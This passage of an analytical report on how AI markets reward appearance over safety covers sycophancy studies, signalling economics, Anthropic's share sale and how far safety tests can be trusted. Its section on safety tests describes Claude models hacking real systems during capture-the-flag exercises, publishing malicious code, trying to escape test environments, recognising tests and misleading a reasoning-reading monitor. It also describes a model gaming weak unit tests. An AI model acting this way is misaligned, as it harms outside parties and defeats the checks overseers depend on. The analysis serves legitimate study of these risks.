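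Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, which they could use for training. In an experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% increased its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on a separate test of similar questions. The model may have become more useful for such questions, more appealing in style, or both. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, but the site's own style adjustments support their view that a high rank doesn't always mean a better model.

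Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every score and limit private testing. In February 2026, Arena released the code behind its rankings, which lets outsiders check the calculation but doesn't by itself reveal unpublished scores. The same month it launched Max, a service that uses more than 5 million votes to choose which model answers each question. Arena had previously used votes only to rank the models.

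### What developers can do about it

One remedy is to have experts rate the answers. In the antibiotics example, suppose they notice the error so reliably that it lowers the score by 2 points instead of 0.8. The warm but wrong answer now scores −0.8, and training at a strength of 5 reduces its share from 20% to under 1%. Training amplifies the raters' preferences whether they are good or bad. But Wen and colleagues point out that developers can't afford to have careful experts rate every answer in large-scale training.

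Developers can avoid relying on human opinion when software can check the answer, for instance by running a program or verifying a proof. This works only if the check is thorough. When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for programs that passed the two simplest tests, it learned to write incorrect programs that passed simple tests and were hard to read. When they rewarded correctness instead, the model misled evaluators far less often. Software can't check the answers to personal questions, such as whether someone owes their sister an apology, and Cheng and colleagues found sycophancy in questions of that kind.

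For such questions, a developer can write down principles and have another AI model judge answers against them. Shapira and colleagues think their results support this approach, because the bias they studied comes from human preferences. But the judging model may have learned the same preferences in its training. Principles also have no effect unless rewards and tests enforce them. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the faulty GPT-4o update.

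Shapira and colleagues propose a more direct correction, which subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. They prove that the right penalty stops training from increasing sycophancy while changing the trained model as little as possible. In the first version of the antibiotics example, the penalty would be 0.4 points, equal to the wrong answer's lead. The model would then endorse the mistake 20% of the time, as it did before training, so the method prevents an increase in sycophancy but doesn't reduce it. The method also needs software to recognise agreement with a false belief, and a model might learn to agree in ways the software misses.

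Whichever method developers use, their tests need to include the conditions under which models fail. Ibrahim and colleagues found the largest problems when they added a user's mistaken belief or sadness to a question, details that standard tests leave out. They suggest training models on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies by skilled therapists. Cheng and colleagues want regulators to require tests for sycophancy before release, because they doubt that market forces will reduce a behaviour that users like.

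The rates published in *Science* and *Nature* in 2026 come from GPT-4o and other models of about its generation, and the models now on sale may be better or worse. Scores from different tests are also hard to compare. The 51% in Cheng's study is the share of cases in which models sided with someone others had judged to be in the wrong, while the 11 points in Ibrahim's study are extra errors caused by warmth training. A developer could truthfully report that its new model rarely agrees with factual mistakes, while the model might still tell most users they were right to shout at a colleague.

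## What do buyers' impressions reward an AI company for doing?

If buyers judge AI systems by impression, a company earns more by improving what buyers can see than by improving what they can't. Safety then pays only if buyers can observe it or if a lack of it eventually costs the company money. Economists worked out much of this reasoning in the 1970s by studying used cars, job applicants and repairs.

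### When buyers cannot see quality

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, showed that a market can fail when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. In his example, the quality of used cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. Each car is worth its quality to its owner and 1.5 times that to a buyer, so every car could be sold at a price that benefits both. But at a price of 1, only owners of cars with quality below 1 will sell. Those cars have an average quality of 0.5, so they are worth 0.75 on average to buyers, who won't pay 1. A lower price also drives out the better of these cars. At any price, the cars for sale are worth on average at most three-quarters of that price to buyers, so nobody trades.

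The AI market has not collapsed in this way, because buyers can see much of what they pay for, such as speed and fluent prose. Another of Akerlof's points fits the AI market better. When buyers judge a product by what they know of the whole group, the returns for good quality "accrue mainly to the entire group". Suppose a company halves the rate at which its chatbot misses infected wounds, but hospitals can't measure the difference. The hospitals may think slightly better of medical chatbots in general, which also helps the company's rivals, but only the company pays for the improvement.

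Buyers of a credence good can't easily judge its quality even after using it, whereas the buyer of a bad car finds out after driving it for a while. Darby and Karni introduced the term in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973). *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter) contrasts such goods with clothes, which people can inspect before buying, and wine, which they can judge once they drink it. In *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006), the typical customer has paid for a repair and still worries that the expert did unnecessary work or charged for work never done.

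An AI system has qualities of all three kinds. A hospital can judge a chatbot's tone at a demonstration, and a programmer can find out in minutes whether a generated program runs. But a doctor may never notice an omission, the most common kind of severe error in the NOHARM study. A mechanic sells the repairs he recommends, but most chatbots don't sell the treatments they recommend, so the greater worry with AI is that quality will be missing without anyone noticing.

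### What makes a signal informative

Sellers of good products can try to prove their quality, but only some kinds of proof work. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) describes an employer who can't tell workers worth 1 from workers worth 2. Getting y units of education costs the less productive workers y and the more productive workers y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least a certain amount of education and 1 to everyone else.

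Suppose the employer requires 1.5 units of education. A less productive worker who met this requirement would keep 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, less than the 1 available without education. A more productive worker would keep 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, which is more than 1. Only the more productive workers get the education, so the employer is correct to believe that educated workers are more productive. Any requirement between 1 and 2 has this result, even though education doesn't make anyone more productive in this example.

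A signal therefore has to be harder for an unsafe company to send than for a safe one. Many trust cues are useless because an unsafe company can adopt a friendly tone or publish a web page about responsible AI as easily as a safe one can. An expensive launch event fails too, since it costs both companies the same. Publishing results from an outside test on new cases is a better signal, since a company with an unsafe product would have to fix it first or accept a bad score. A company can send a similar signal by letting outsiders criticise its safety claims, as the evaluation group METR did with Anthropic's risk report.

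Accurate signals can also be wasteful. In Spence's example, an employer who requires 1.9 units of education learns no more about workers than one who requires 1.1, but the more productive workers must get more education to qualify. An expensive AI safety certificate could likewise identify the safer companies without making any product safer.

### A model of appearance and safety

A company also has to divide its effort between what buyers reward and what they don't. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) uses the example of paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. If preparing pupils for tests and encouraging their curiosity compete for a teacher's time, a bonus for test scores leads teachers to put less effort into encouraging curiosity. If success at one makes the other easier, the bonus is more worthwhile.

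The effect can be strong enough that it is best to pay no bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a builder whose client can check whether the work finishes on time but can't measure its quality. If speed and quality depend on the same limited attention, even a small bonus for finishing on time would lead the builder to neglect quality altogether. Under a fixed fee, the builder is still willing to do some work and has no reason to favour speed.

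A simple model applies this to an AI company. The company puts effort p into appearance and s into safety. It earns

a·p + b·s

and pays

½(p² + s²) + k·p·s

Here a and b are what the company earns from each unit of effort on appearance and safety, respectively. If k is positive, effort on one makes effort on the other more expensive, for instance because both need the same engineers. If k is negative, effort on one makes effort on the other cheaper.

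The company increases each kind of effort until one more unit would cost as much as it earns. This happens when p + k·s = a and s + k·p = b, which together give

s = (b − k·a) / (1 − k²)

If this is negative, the company puts no effort into safety. The table shows the results when a = 1.

| Interaction (k) | Earnings from safety (b) | Effort on appearance (p) | Effort on safety (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
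| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.93 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 0 | 0.6 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| −0.5 | 0.6 | 1.73 | 1.47 |
| −0.5 | 0.8 | 1.87 | 1.73 |

When the two efforts compete (k = 0.5), raising b from 0.6 to 0.8 triples the effort on safety. Raising a, the reward for appearance, from 1 to 1.2 while b stays at 0.6 cuts safety effort from 0.13 to zero. But when the efforts support each other (k = −0.5), the same rise in a increases safety effort from 1.47 to 1.60.

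### What the result depends on

The most important assumption is the sign of k, which probably differs between kinds of safety. Ibrahim and colleagues found that training models to be warmer made them less accurate, which suggests a positive k. Refusing a harmful request also tends to displease the user. But a model that invents fewer facts is safer and more impressive to anyone who checks. Shapira and colleagues found that using a reward model to select answers reduced sycophancy on most questions, even though the reward model had learned from people's preferences. Buyers who reward good impressions may therefore get more of some kinds of safety and less of others.

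With k at 0.5, raising b by 0.2 adds about 0.27 to safety effort as long as the company makes both kinds of effort. This triples safety effort in the example only because it starts near zero. If b rose from 1.2 to 1.4, safety effort would grow by 29%. The example also uses straight-line earnings and a particular cost formula for convenience, and it leaves out the rivals and long-lasting reputations that real companies have.

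In the model, b covers every way safety makes the company money, including buyers who check for it, contract renewals and avoided lawsuits. It doesn't cover harm to other people unless they can make the company pay. If a hospital's chatbot injures a patient and the hospital never finds out why, the injury doesn't affect b.

The model also assumes that the company cares only about earnings. Suppose k is 0.5 and b is 0.6, but the company chooses a safety effort of 0.4 because its founders want to. If it adjusts its effort on appearance to match, it earns 0.48 instead of 0.507, about 5% less. In this example, a company that values safety for its own sake could afford the difference unless its investors insisted on maximum earnings.

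Buyers can also change what they reward. A government that scores suppliers' bids directly sets something like a and b. Under Ontario's scoring of AI scribes, a supplier could gain more by opening an office in the province than by correcting its scribe's notes. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest another remedy, giving the easily measured tasks to one person and the others to someone else. An AI company could do this with a separate safety team whose pay doesn't depend on sales or user ratings.

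### Safety as a selling point

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, presents itself as a safety company, including to investors when it sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its October prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), describes the company's legal structure on the first page as consistent with its "commitment to artificial intelligence ('AI') safety and responsibility". Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against those of the people it affects and a stated public purpose. A trust whose members have no financial stake can generally elect most of the board.

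Giving up control of the board to the trust could be a good signal in Spence's sense, because a company that planned to put profit first would lose more by doing so. The signal's value depends on how much power the trust really has. The company's founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, and that it looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

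Anthropic also tells investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Securities law requires companies to tell buyers of their shares what could go wrong, as Direct Message News notes in *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026), so the warning is poor evidence that Anthropic is more candid than a rival that has never had to write a prospectus. Mowshowitz, who read the prospectus closely, thinks it plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety.

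Being known for safety also carries risks. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company's prospectus mentions possible "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" because of its views on AI safety. These risks make it less likely that Anthropic's safety message is only a way to win customers, but they don't prove that the company is sincere, since a backlash would hurt an insincere company about as much.

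### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before the shares began trading, a group of scientists, legal scholars and technology figures published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The statement says Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and accuses the company of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while weakening its pledges. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised the statement. The signers include the Nobel economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, as well as people who want AI development to go as fast as possible.

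*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports three charges by the organisers. They say Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, while presenting it to investors as a core advantage. They also say the company dropped its unilateral commitments in February 2026 to pause development, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus supports the first charge. He describes recursive self-improvement as the core of the business plan, and notes that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve it.

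None of this shows that Anthropic is less safe than its competitors. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) compared nine companies' safety practices. Anthropic came first with a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. The institute's founder and chair, Max Tegmark, also signed the statement, which is consistent with this ranking because the best grade can still be inadequate. The index relies on public data and information from the companies, and it grades their practices more than their models' behaviour, so a high grade doesn't guarantee a safe product.

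The signers say they chose Anthropic, even though its rivals are also racing to build superintelligence, because it "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company". People are therefore more likely to hold a company to safety standards if it has a reputation for safety. That could encourage Anthropic to keep its promises, but it could also lead other companies to make fewer promises, since a company that never claimed to be safe can't be accused of hypocrisy.

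Anthropic's defence is that safety still guides the company. At the listing, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that "an obsession with safety and public benefit" had been part of the company from the start, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). TBPN Digest (2026) reports that Amodei has also argued that even less safe models from Anthropic would be better than unsafe ones controlled by authoritarian governments. If he is right, a company can race and still care about safety. But any company that thinks well of itself could make the same argument, so buyers learn little from it.

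The statement did not stop people from buying the shares. Anthropic sold them for $83 each, and they closed the first day 17% higher, at $97.17. Nobody knows what price they would have reached without the statement. Investors also have different interests from customers, and some may have bought the shares because Anthropic is racing.

### Promises to pause

A promise to pause could show buyers which companies are safer, because a company with better safeguards expects to need fewer pauses. Suppose, with invented figures, that the promise brings in $3 billion of extra business and a pause would cost $20 billion. A company that thinks it has a 5% chance of having to pause expects a cost of $1 billion, so it gains by promising, while one that puts the chance at 40% expects a cost of $8 billion and would lose by promising.

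This works only if companies can't withdraw the promise when it becomes inconvenient. If they can, both will make it, because they give up almost nothing by doing so.

Anthropic cited competitive pressure and a lack of federal regulation when it changed its commitments, according to TBPN Digest. In the example, competition can make a relatively safe company give up its promise. If a pause would cost the company $100 billion in business lost to rivals, even a 5% chance of pausing would mean an expected cost of $5 billion, more than the promise brings in. When the company drops the promise, buyers lose one way of telling it apart from a careless one and have less reason to believe the next promise, though the company may be as careful as before.

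Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators even if other companies don't, but will slow development only if the whole industry does. The condition on slowing down follows from the same reasoning, since a pause by every company wouldn't send customers to a rival.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a general move away from earlier promises, which suggests that other companies face similar pressures. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all used to ban military uses of their models but gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026.

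### Publishing incidents

By mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its AI agents misbehaved, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). A company can publish only the cases it has noticed, so the length of such a list partly reflects how well the company notices misbehavior, even though the list seems to count against it.

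Suppose company A's agents misbehave 20 times, and the company detects and publishes 90% of the cases. Company B's agents misbehave 60 times, but it detects and publishes only 10%. A would list 18 incidents and B would list 6. A buyer who preferred the shorter list would choose B, which had three times as many incidents, and would reward it for detecting and publishing a smaller share of them.

Publishing incidents can still be a useful signal, because a company whose incidents are minor loses less by describing them than one whose agents have done something terrible. If buyers assumed the worst of companies that published nothing, the companies with better records would have a reason to publish, and those with slightly worse records would soon have to follow. But buyers may not be so suspicious, since people in Pfeuffer's experiment did not assume the worst of products without a label.

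The number of incidents is therefore a poor basis for comparing companies. A buyer would learn more from a description of how each company searched for incidents, particularly if it included the share of agents' actions that anyone had checked.

### Do customers come or leave over safety?

Anthropic's revenue suggests that customers respond more to how well its models work than to its safety stance. Revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 45% from the quarter before, which Mowshowitz calls slow by the company's standards. He thinks growth slowed mainly because of how good the models were in practice. People disliked several versions of Claude Opus, while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. He also mentions problems with data retention and a possible seasonal dip.

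This is one commentator's explanation, and total revenue can't show why any particular customer came or left. The growth makes it unlikely that the February change drove away a large share of customers, but a smaller loss could easily go unnoticed in a total growing so fast. Some buyers may have approved of the change, and many probably never heard of it. To measure the effect, researchers would need to follow the same customers before and after such a change and compare them with customers of a company that had changed nothing.

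Military work is a clearer example of safety policy affecting who can buy. A company that bans military use cannot sell to defence ministries unless it lifts the ban. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's index found companies seeking defence partnerships, and Anthropic's prospectus lists the Pentagon among its risk factors. Here, at least some large customers reward a company for having fewer restrictions. Whether fewer restrictions make the company less safe depends partly on what one thinks AI should do in war.

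A company's low grade for safety practices also doesn't always mean that its customers are neglecting safety. Mistral, which came last in the index, told Axios that it releases its models' weights, the numbers that make a model work, so businesses can build in their own controls. This is a fair point about customers with the skill to do so, but a small clinic probably couldn't, and customers' ability to add controls gives Mistral no reason to build them itself.

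Employees may be harder to impress than customers, because they can see more of what a company does. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, announced his resignation from Anthropic. He said that the two companies cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety (Fortune, 2026). Colleagues who stayed may disagree. But if enough skilled people refuse to work for a careless company, safety becomes more profitable even when customers can't judge it.

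### Repeat business, liability and insurance

Markets can reward quality that buyers can't see at first. Akerlof listed guarantees, brand names, chains and licences as ways this happens. A brand name lets customers retaliate against a bad product by avoiding everything else the company sells. In his model, Spence deliberately left out sellers who return to the market often enough to build a reputation for honesty. AI companies are sellers of that kind, because they want customers to renew their contracts and buy the next model.

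A company that expects to be selling AI in ten years has much to lose from a scandal, and a famous company has more to lose than an unknown one. This is a serious objection to the pessimistic version of the argument. Anthropic lists its chief executive's reputation as a risk to the business. OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o within days of its release, even though users had liked it in tests.

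But customers can punish a company only for failures they notice. People complained about GPT-4o's flattery because it was obvious. A doctor who never learns that an AI left something out has no reason to cancel a subscription. Repeat business therefore gives a company a reason to avoid visible failures, including some very harmful ones, but much less reason to prevent the undetected errors that make AI a credence good.

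Liability could fill part of this gap, because a victim can sue years later and a court can have experts examine what went wrong. A guarantee also moves the risk from the buyer to the seller, as Akerlof noted. At present, the user may bear the loss. In the case of the faulty brief drafted with CoCounsel, the court penalised the lawyer but not the tool's supplier.

Even a liable supplier pays only when someone traces the harm to its product. Suppose one use in 10,000 causes $1 million of harm, or $100 per use on average. If one victim in 50 discovers the cause and wins full compensation, the supplier expects to pay $2 per use. It would then have little reason to spend $10 per use on preventing the harm, although this would save society a net $90 per use. Courts could correct this with higher damages, but no award can deter a company from risking a disaster that costs more than the company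 is worth.

An insurer that covers AI failures loses money when they happen, so it has a reason to test products and charge less to cover the safer ones. It can also spread the cost of testing over many customers, which a single clinic can't do.

But insurers can face Akerlof's problem themselves. He used it to explain why people over 65 had trouble getting medical insurance. When the price rises, the healthiest people stop buying first. Suppose half of AI suppliers expect $1 million a year in claims and the other half $5 million. An insurer that can't tell them apart would have to charge at least $3 million to break even. Many of the safer suppliers would refuse to pay three times their expected losses, and as they left, the premium would rise towards $5 million. Insurance would reward safety only if the insurer had a test that could tell safe suppliers from dangerous ones, because otherwise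 both would be charged the same premium.

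## How far can safety measurements themselves be relied on?

A deployer who relied on published safety tests would probably choose better than one who went by a product's name or manner, but could still be badly wrong about how safe the model was. The test may not measure what its name suggests. The model may have been trained on the test, or may detect that it is being tested. The deployer may use the model in conditions the test didn't cover, and the developer may report results selectively.

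### Whether a test measures what its name suggests

A test has construct validity if it measures what it is supposed to measure. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models. Many of the benchmarks set out to measure something vague or disputed, such as harmlessness, and only 16% used statistical tests to compare models. Suppose one model scores 91% for harmlessness and another 89% on a test of 500 questions. A buyer may not know what the testers counted as harmless, and chance alone could easily produce the gap.

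Safety scores can also rise because models become more capable. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues gave dozens of models each a capability score based on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, then checked how strongly results on each safety benchmark correlated with that score. Many correlated strongly, including those on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Results on tests of social bias mostly did not. On tests of dangerous knowledge, more capable models scored as less safe because they knew more. Ren and colleagues warned that developers could present gains in capability as progress on safety.

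Such benchmarks can still be useful, since a hospital benefits from a model that repeats fewer misconceptions, whatever the reason. But the score adds little if the hospital already knows how capable the model is. With a correlation of 0.9, capability would account for 81% of the variation in safety scores. Only the other 19% could help a hospital choose between two equally capable models, and some of that would be noise.

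The models in that study are now old. More recent evidence from Anthropic's Claude models shows that a highly capable model can still be reckless.

### Safety tests that missed reckless behaviour

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In these capture-the-flag exercises, a model has to get into a target machine in an invented scenario and retrieve hidden information. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

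Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name similar to its fictional target's, downloaded users' data and deleted records. An internal research model broke into an unrelated system but stopped once it concluded that the system was real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked outsiders after it could not abort its task.

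Anthropic's audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. They had never included a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and could not be solved within its limits. The incidents also occurred in runs of roughly 10 to 34 hours, and Anthropic is now adapting its tests to cover tasks with thousands of steps and tasks that are impossible as set. Ordinary work can also be long and impossible as set, for example when a company gives an agent a long job but forgets to grant it access to a file it needs.

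Differences between testing and ordinary use can also make a product look less safe than it is. The exercises ran without the safeguards Anthropic adds to its released models. Anthropic found that the cybersecurity filters on one of its public models would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth. A separate safeguard, which checks its coding agent's actions, would have blocked two of them. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. A buyer therefore needs test results for the whole product, including its safeguards, as well as for the model alone.

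After the incidents, Anthropic built simulations to measure how readily its models would break limits to complete a task. The table shows how often three of the models did so.

| Simulation | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking exercise with no permitted solution: severely harmful action | about 80% | about 30% | about 30% |
| Software tasks: attempt to leave the closed test environment | 59% | 15% | 0% |
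| Simplified copy of an attack on Hugging Face, an AI platform | 0% | 0% | 0% |

All three simulations are about recklessness, yet Mythos 5's rate ranges from 0% to 80%. A buyer who saw only the last row would think the three models equally safe. Mythos 5 never does better than the two newer models, so the comparison between models is more reliable than any single percentage.

Comparisons between models can also change with the test. On a measure of biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, Mythos 5 scored slightly better on average than Opus 4.6 and several other older models. Anthropic's caption for the software tasks describes Mythos 5 as the model most likely to try to leave the test environment, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 has a higher rate in the chart, at 70%.

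### Models that recognise a test

The 30% rate for the newer models is hard to interpret because they took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. An AI system wrote the simulation's messages that were supposed to come from people, which may have made the simulation obvious. A model that takes harmful actions only in an obvious simulation might behave well on a real company's network.

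Mythos 5 had also repeatedly stated, wrongly, that it was in a simulation. To find out how much this mattered, Anthropic restarted the model from different points in the incident with edited evidence. When the edits made it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 was more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions did not meaningfully change. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of the model that saw the same evidence without the preceding context were much more likely to interpret it as coming from a real system.

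A model's explanation of its own behaviour can also distort measurements. Anthropic tested one of its monitoring systems, which uses another AI model to look for dangerous behaviour, on the record of the Mythos 5 incident. The system flagged about 1% of the actions when it could read Mythos 5's reasoning and about 50% when it could not.

For a buyer, the greater danger is a model that recognises a test and behaves better than usual. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond what testers intended in nine of 43 runs of a hacking exercise, affecting real people and organisations. The exercise was run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Newer models have behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this is due to better training or to the models' awareness of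 being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). A buyer would benefit from better training, but awareness of tests would only make the scores less informative.

Evaluators had anticipated this problem. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) gave models' awareness of being tested as one reason Anthropic might be overconfident about how its models tend to behave. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) acknowledges as a limitation that this awareness may be more common than the company believes.

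A model may also do well because its training resembled the test, much as general-purpose models may have seen public medical exam questions before answering them. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether companies have trained their models to game alignment benchmarks. In response to the incidents, Anthropic trains models on tasks that it has made impossible and rewards them for accepting failure, and it now also tests them on an impossible hacking exercise. A better score on that exercise could reflect greater caution in general or familiarity with impossible exercises.

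There is some evidence of greater caution in this case. Anthropic's newest models showed biased reasoning less often, even in scenarios kept out of their training, and the company had not been tracking the problem closely when it trained them. But a buyer can make this argument only if the developer explains how its training relates to its tests.

### What developers report

A developer's first account of a failure may be wrong even if it is sincere. In July 2026, after reviewing 141,006 test runs, Anthropic disclosed three of the four incidents. It described them as closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because Claude seemed to believe its targets were part of the simulation. In September, Anthropic withdrew this explanation and said it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed.

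According to a list of criticisms reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic had also written to Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", and later retreated from this claim. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei, the chief executive, accepted that this could have been handled better. A buyer who read only the July account would have blamed a faulty test environment and seen little reason to worry about the model.

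The first search for incidents was incomplete too. Anthropic found the fourth incident while gathering records for METR, then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. Anthropic deserves credit for the correction, but few buyers check whether a developer has revised an old statement.

Outside reviewers can see more than the public, but they can't always share what they see. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, which affects how soon more dangerous models might arrive. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is a reasonable concern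 commercially, and also on safety grounds for anyone who wants AI development to slow down. But readers still have to trust METR's judgement on those points, because they can't check it.

A developer can also leave a misleading impression without stating anything false. Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that, in the private version of the report, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, so the public statement may well have been correct, but it sounded much more certain than the private one.

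### What METR's agreement on "low" risk means

In its August report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low. Its previous report, in February, had rated the risk "very low", according to a blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR examined the argument for the August rating in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They call their review relatively lightweight because they worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

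The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

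A buyer who reads only that METR agrees the risk is low could easily conclude that METR has found the models well aligned. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model has a 20% chance of being dangerously misaligned and, if it is, a 0.1% chance of being able to cause a catastrophe. The overall risk is 0.02%. If the next model is no better aligned but has a 5% chance of being able to cause one, the risk is 1%, or 50 times higher. A buyer who attributed the first model's low risk to good alignment would have no reason to expect this increase.

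Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities models need for AI research are also getting harder to measure. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A buyer therefore can't assume that a rating from July applies to a model released in November.

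The rating also concerns catastrophes, so a hospital can learn almost nothing from it about how often a chatbot misses an infected wound. It doesn't show that Anthropic's models are riskier than those of a company that has never published such a report or let outsiders criticise it. Limited capability is some reassurance for a buyer with a modest use in mind, since a model that can't cause a catastrophe is safe in that respect whatever its inclinations. The buyer has to check again when the model changes.

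### When experience and reputation add information

Anthropic relied partly on experience when it chose which of two trained versions of Mythos 5 to release. The first was trained partly on tasks that teach a model to respect limits. The second was trained without those tasks and was also penalised for asking the user unnecessary questions. It did slightly worse in alignment tests, but the difference was no larger than the variation Anthropic had seen between earlier runs. Employees found the second version much more usable, and Anthropic released it.

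Anthropic is now reasonably confident that leaving out those tasks was a mistake, and thinks it probably contributed to Mythos 5's unusual misalignment. The employees may have been right about usability, which they could experience directly, but a few weeks of ordinary work would rarely reveal how a model behaves when it spends 20 hours on an impossible task. The test results pointed in the right direction but were too weak to outweigh the employees' strong impression.

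People who used OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o noticed the flattery, which the tests had missed. Flattery can appear in almost any conversation, so people who talked to the model at length had a good chance of seeing it. Experience of using a model is most useful for finding common failures that users can recognise, particularly those nobody has thought to test for.

A firm that deploys an AI agent also learns how it performs on the firm's own tasks, which a published benchmark can't show. If the firm gives the agent 1,000 similar tasks and sees no failures, it can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.3%, provided it would have noticed every failure. If it would notice only one failure in ten, it can only be that confident that the rate is below 3%. Even a rate below 0.3% offers little reassurance if a single failure could ruin the firm.

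A product's reputation pools the experience of many customers, so it can provide more evidence than one customer's experience. But if customers can't detect the product's errors, many satisfied customers add little to what one customer knows.

Reputation also usually belongs to a company, even though its models can behave differently from one version to the next. Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 come from the same developer but behaved very differently in the simulated software tasks, and a buyer could not have distinguished them by the developer's reputation for safety. A record of publishing unfavourable results is more useful, because a company with such a record is less likely to be hiding serious problems when it reports none in a new model.

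## How can safety evidence be made useful to deployers?

Deployers can act on safety evidence if it describes how the product they are being offered performs on work like theirs, and if someone on their staff can interpret it. The documents that suppliers give buyers often meet neither condition. The most detailed evidence of this comes from US local government, where many agencies ask every supplier the same questions.

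### What suppliers tell public buyers

The GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 US public-sector organisations, publishes a fact sheet with 23 open-ended questions for AI suppliers. The questions cover a system's purpose, its training data, how well it performs and when it performs badly. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) analyses 39 completed sheets and interviews with nine people from suppliers and ten from public bodies.

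Two of the researchers scored the sheets from 1 to 3 for how much they revealed. Suppliers did best at explaining what a product was for, with 16 sheets earning the top score. Twenty-two sheets earned the lowest score for information on training data. One supplier wrote only that it had used "tens of thousands of images".

Twenty-one sheets contained no performance results. Eighteen of these mentioned a measure, such as accuracy, without giving a number. Suppliers that gave figures usually described their test data as internal or proprietary, and none had used public test data, so a city could not compare figures across products.

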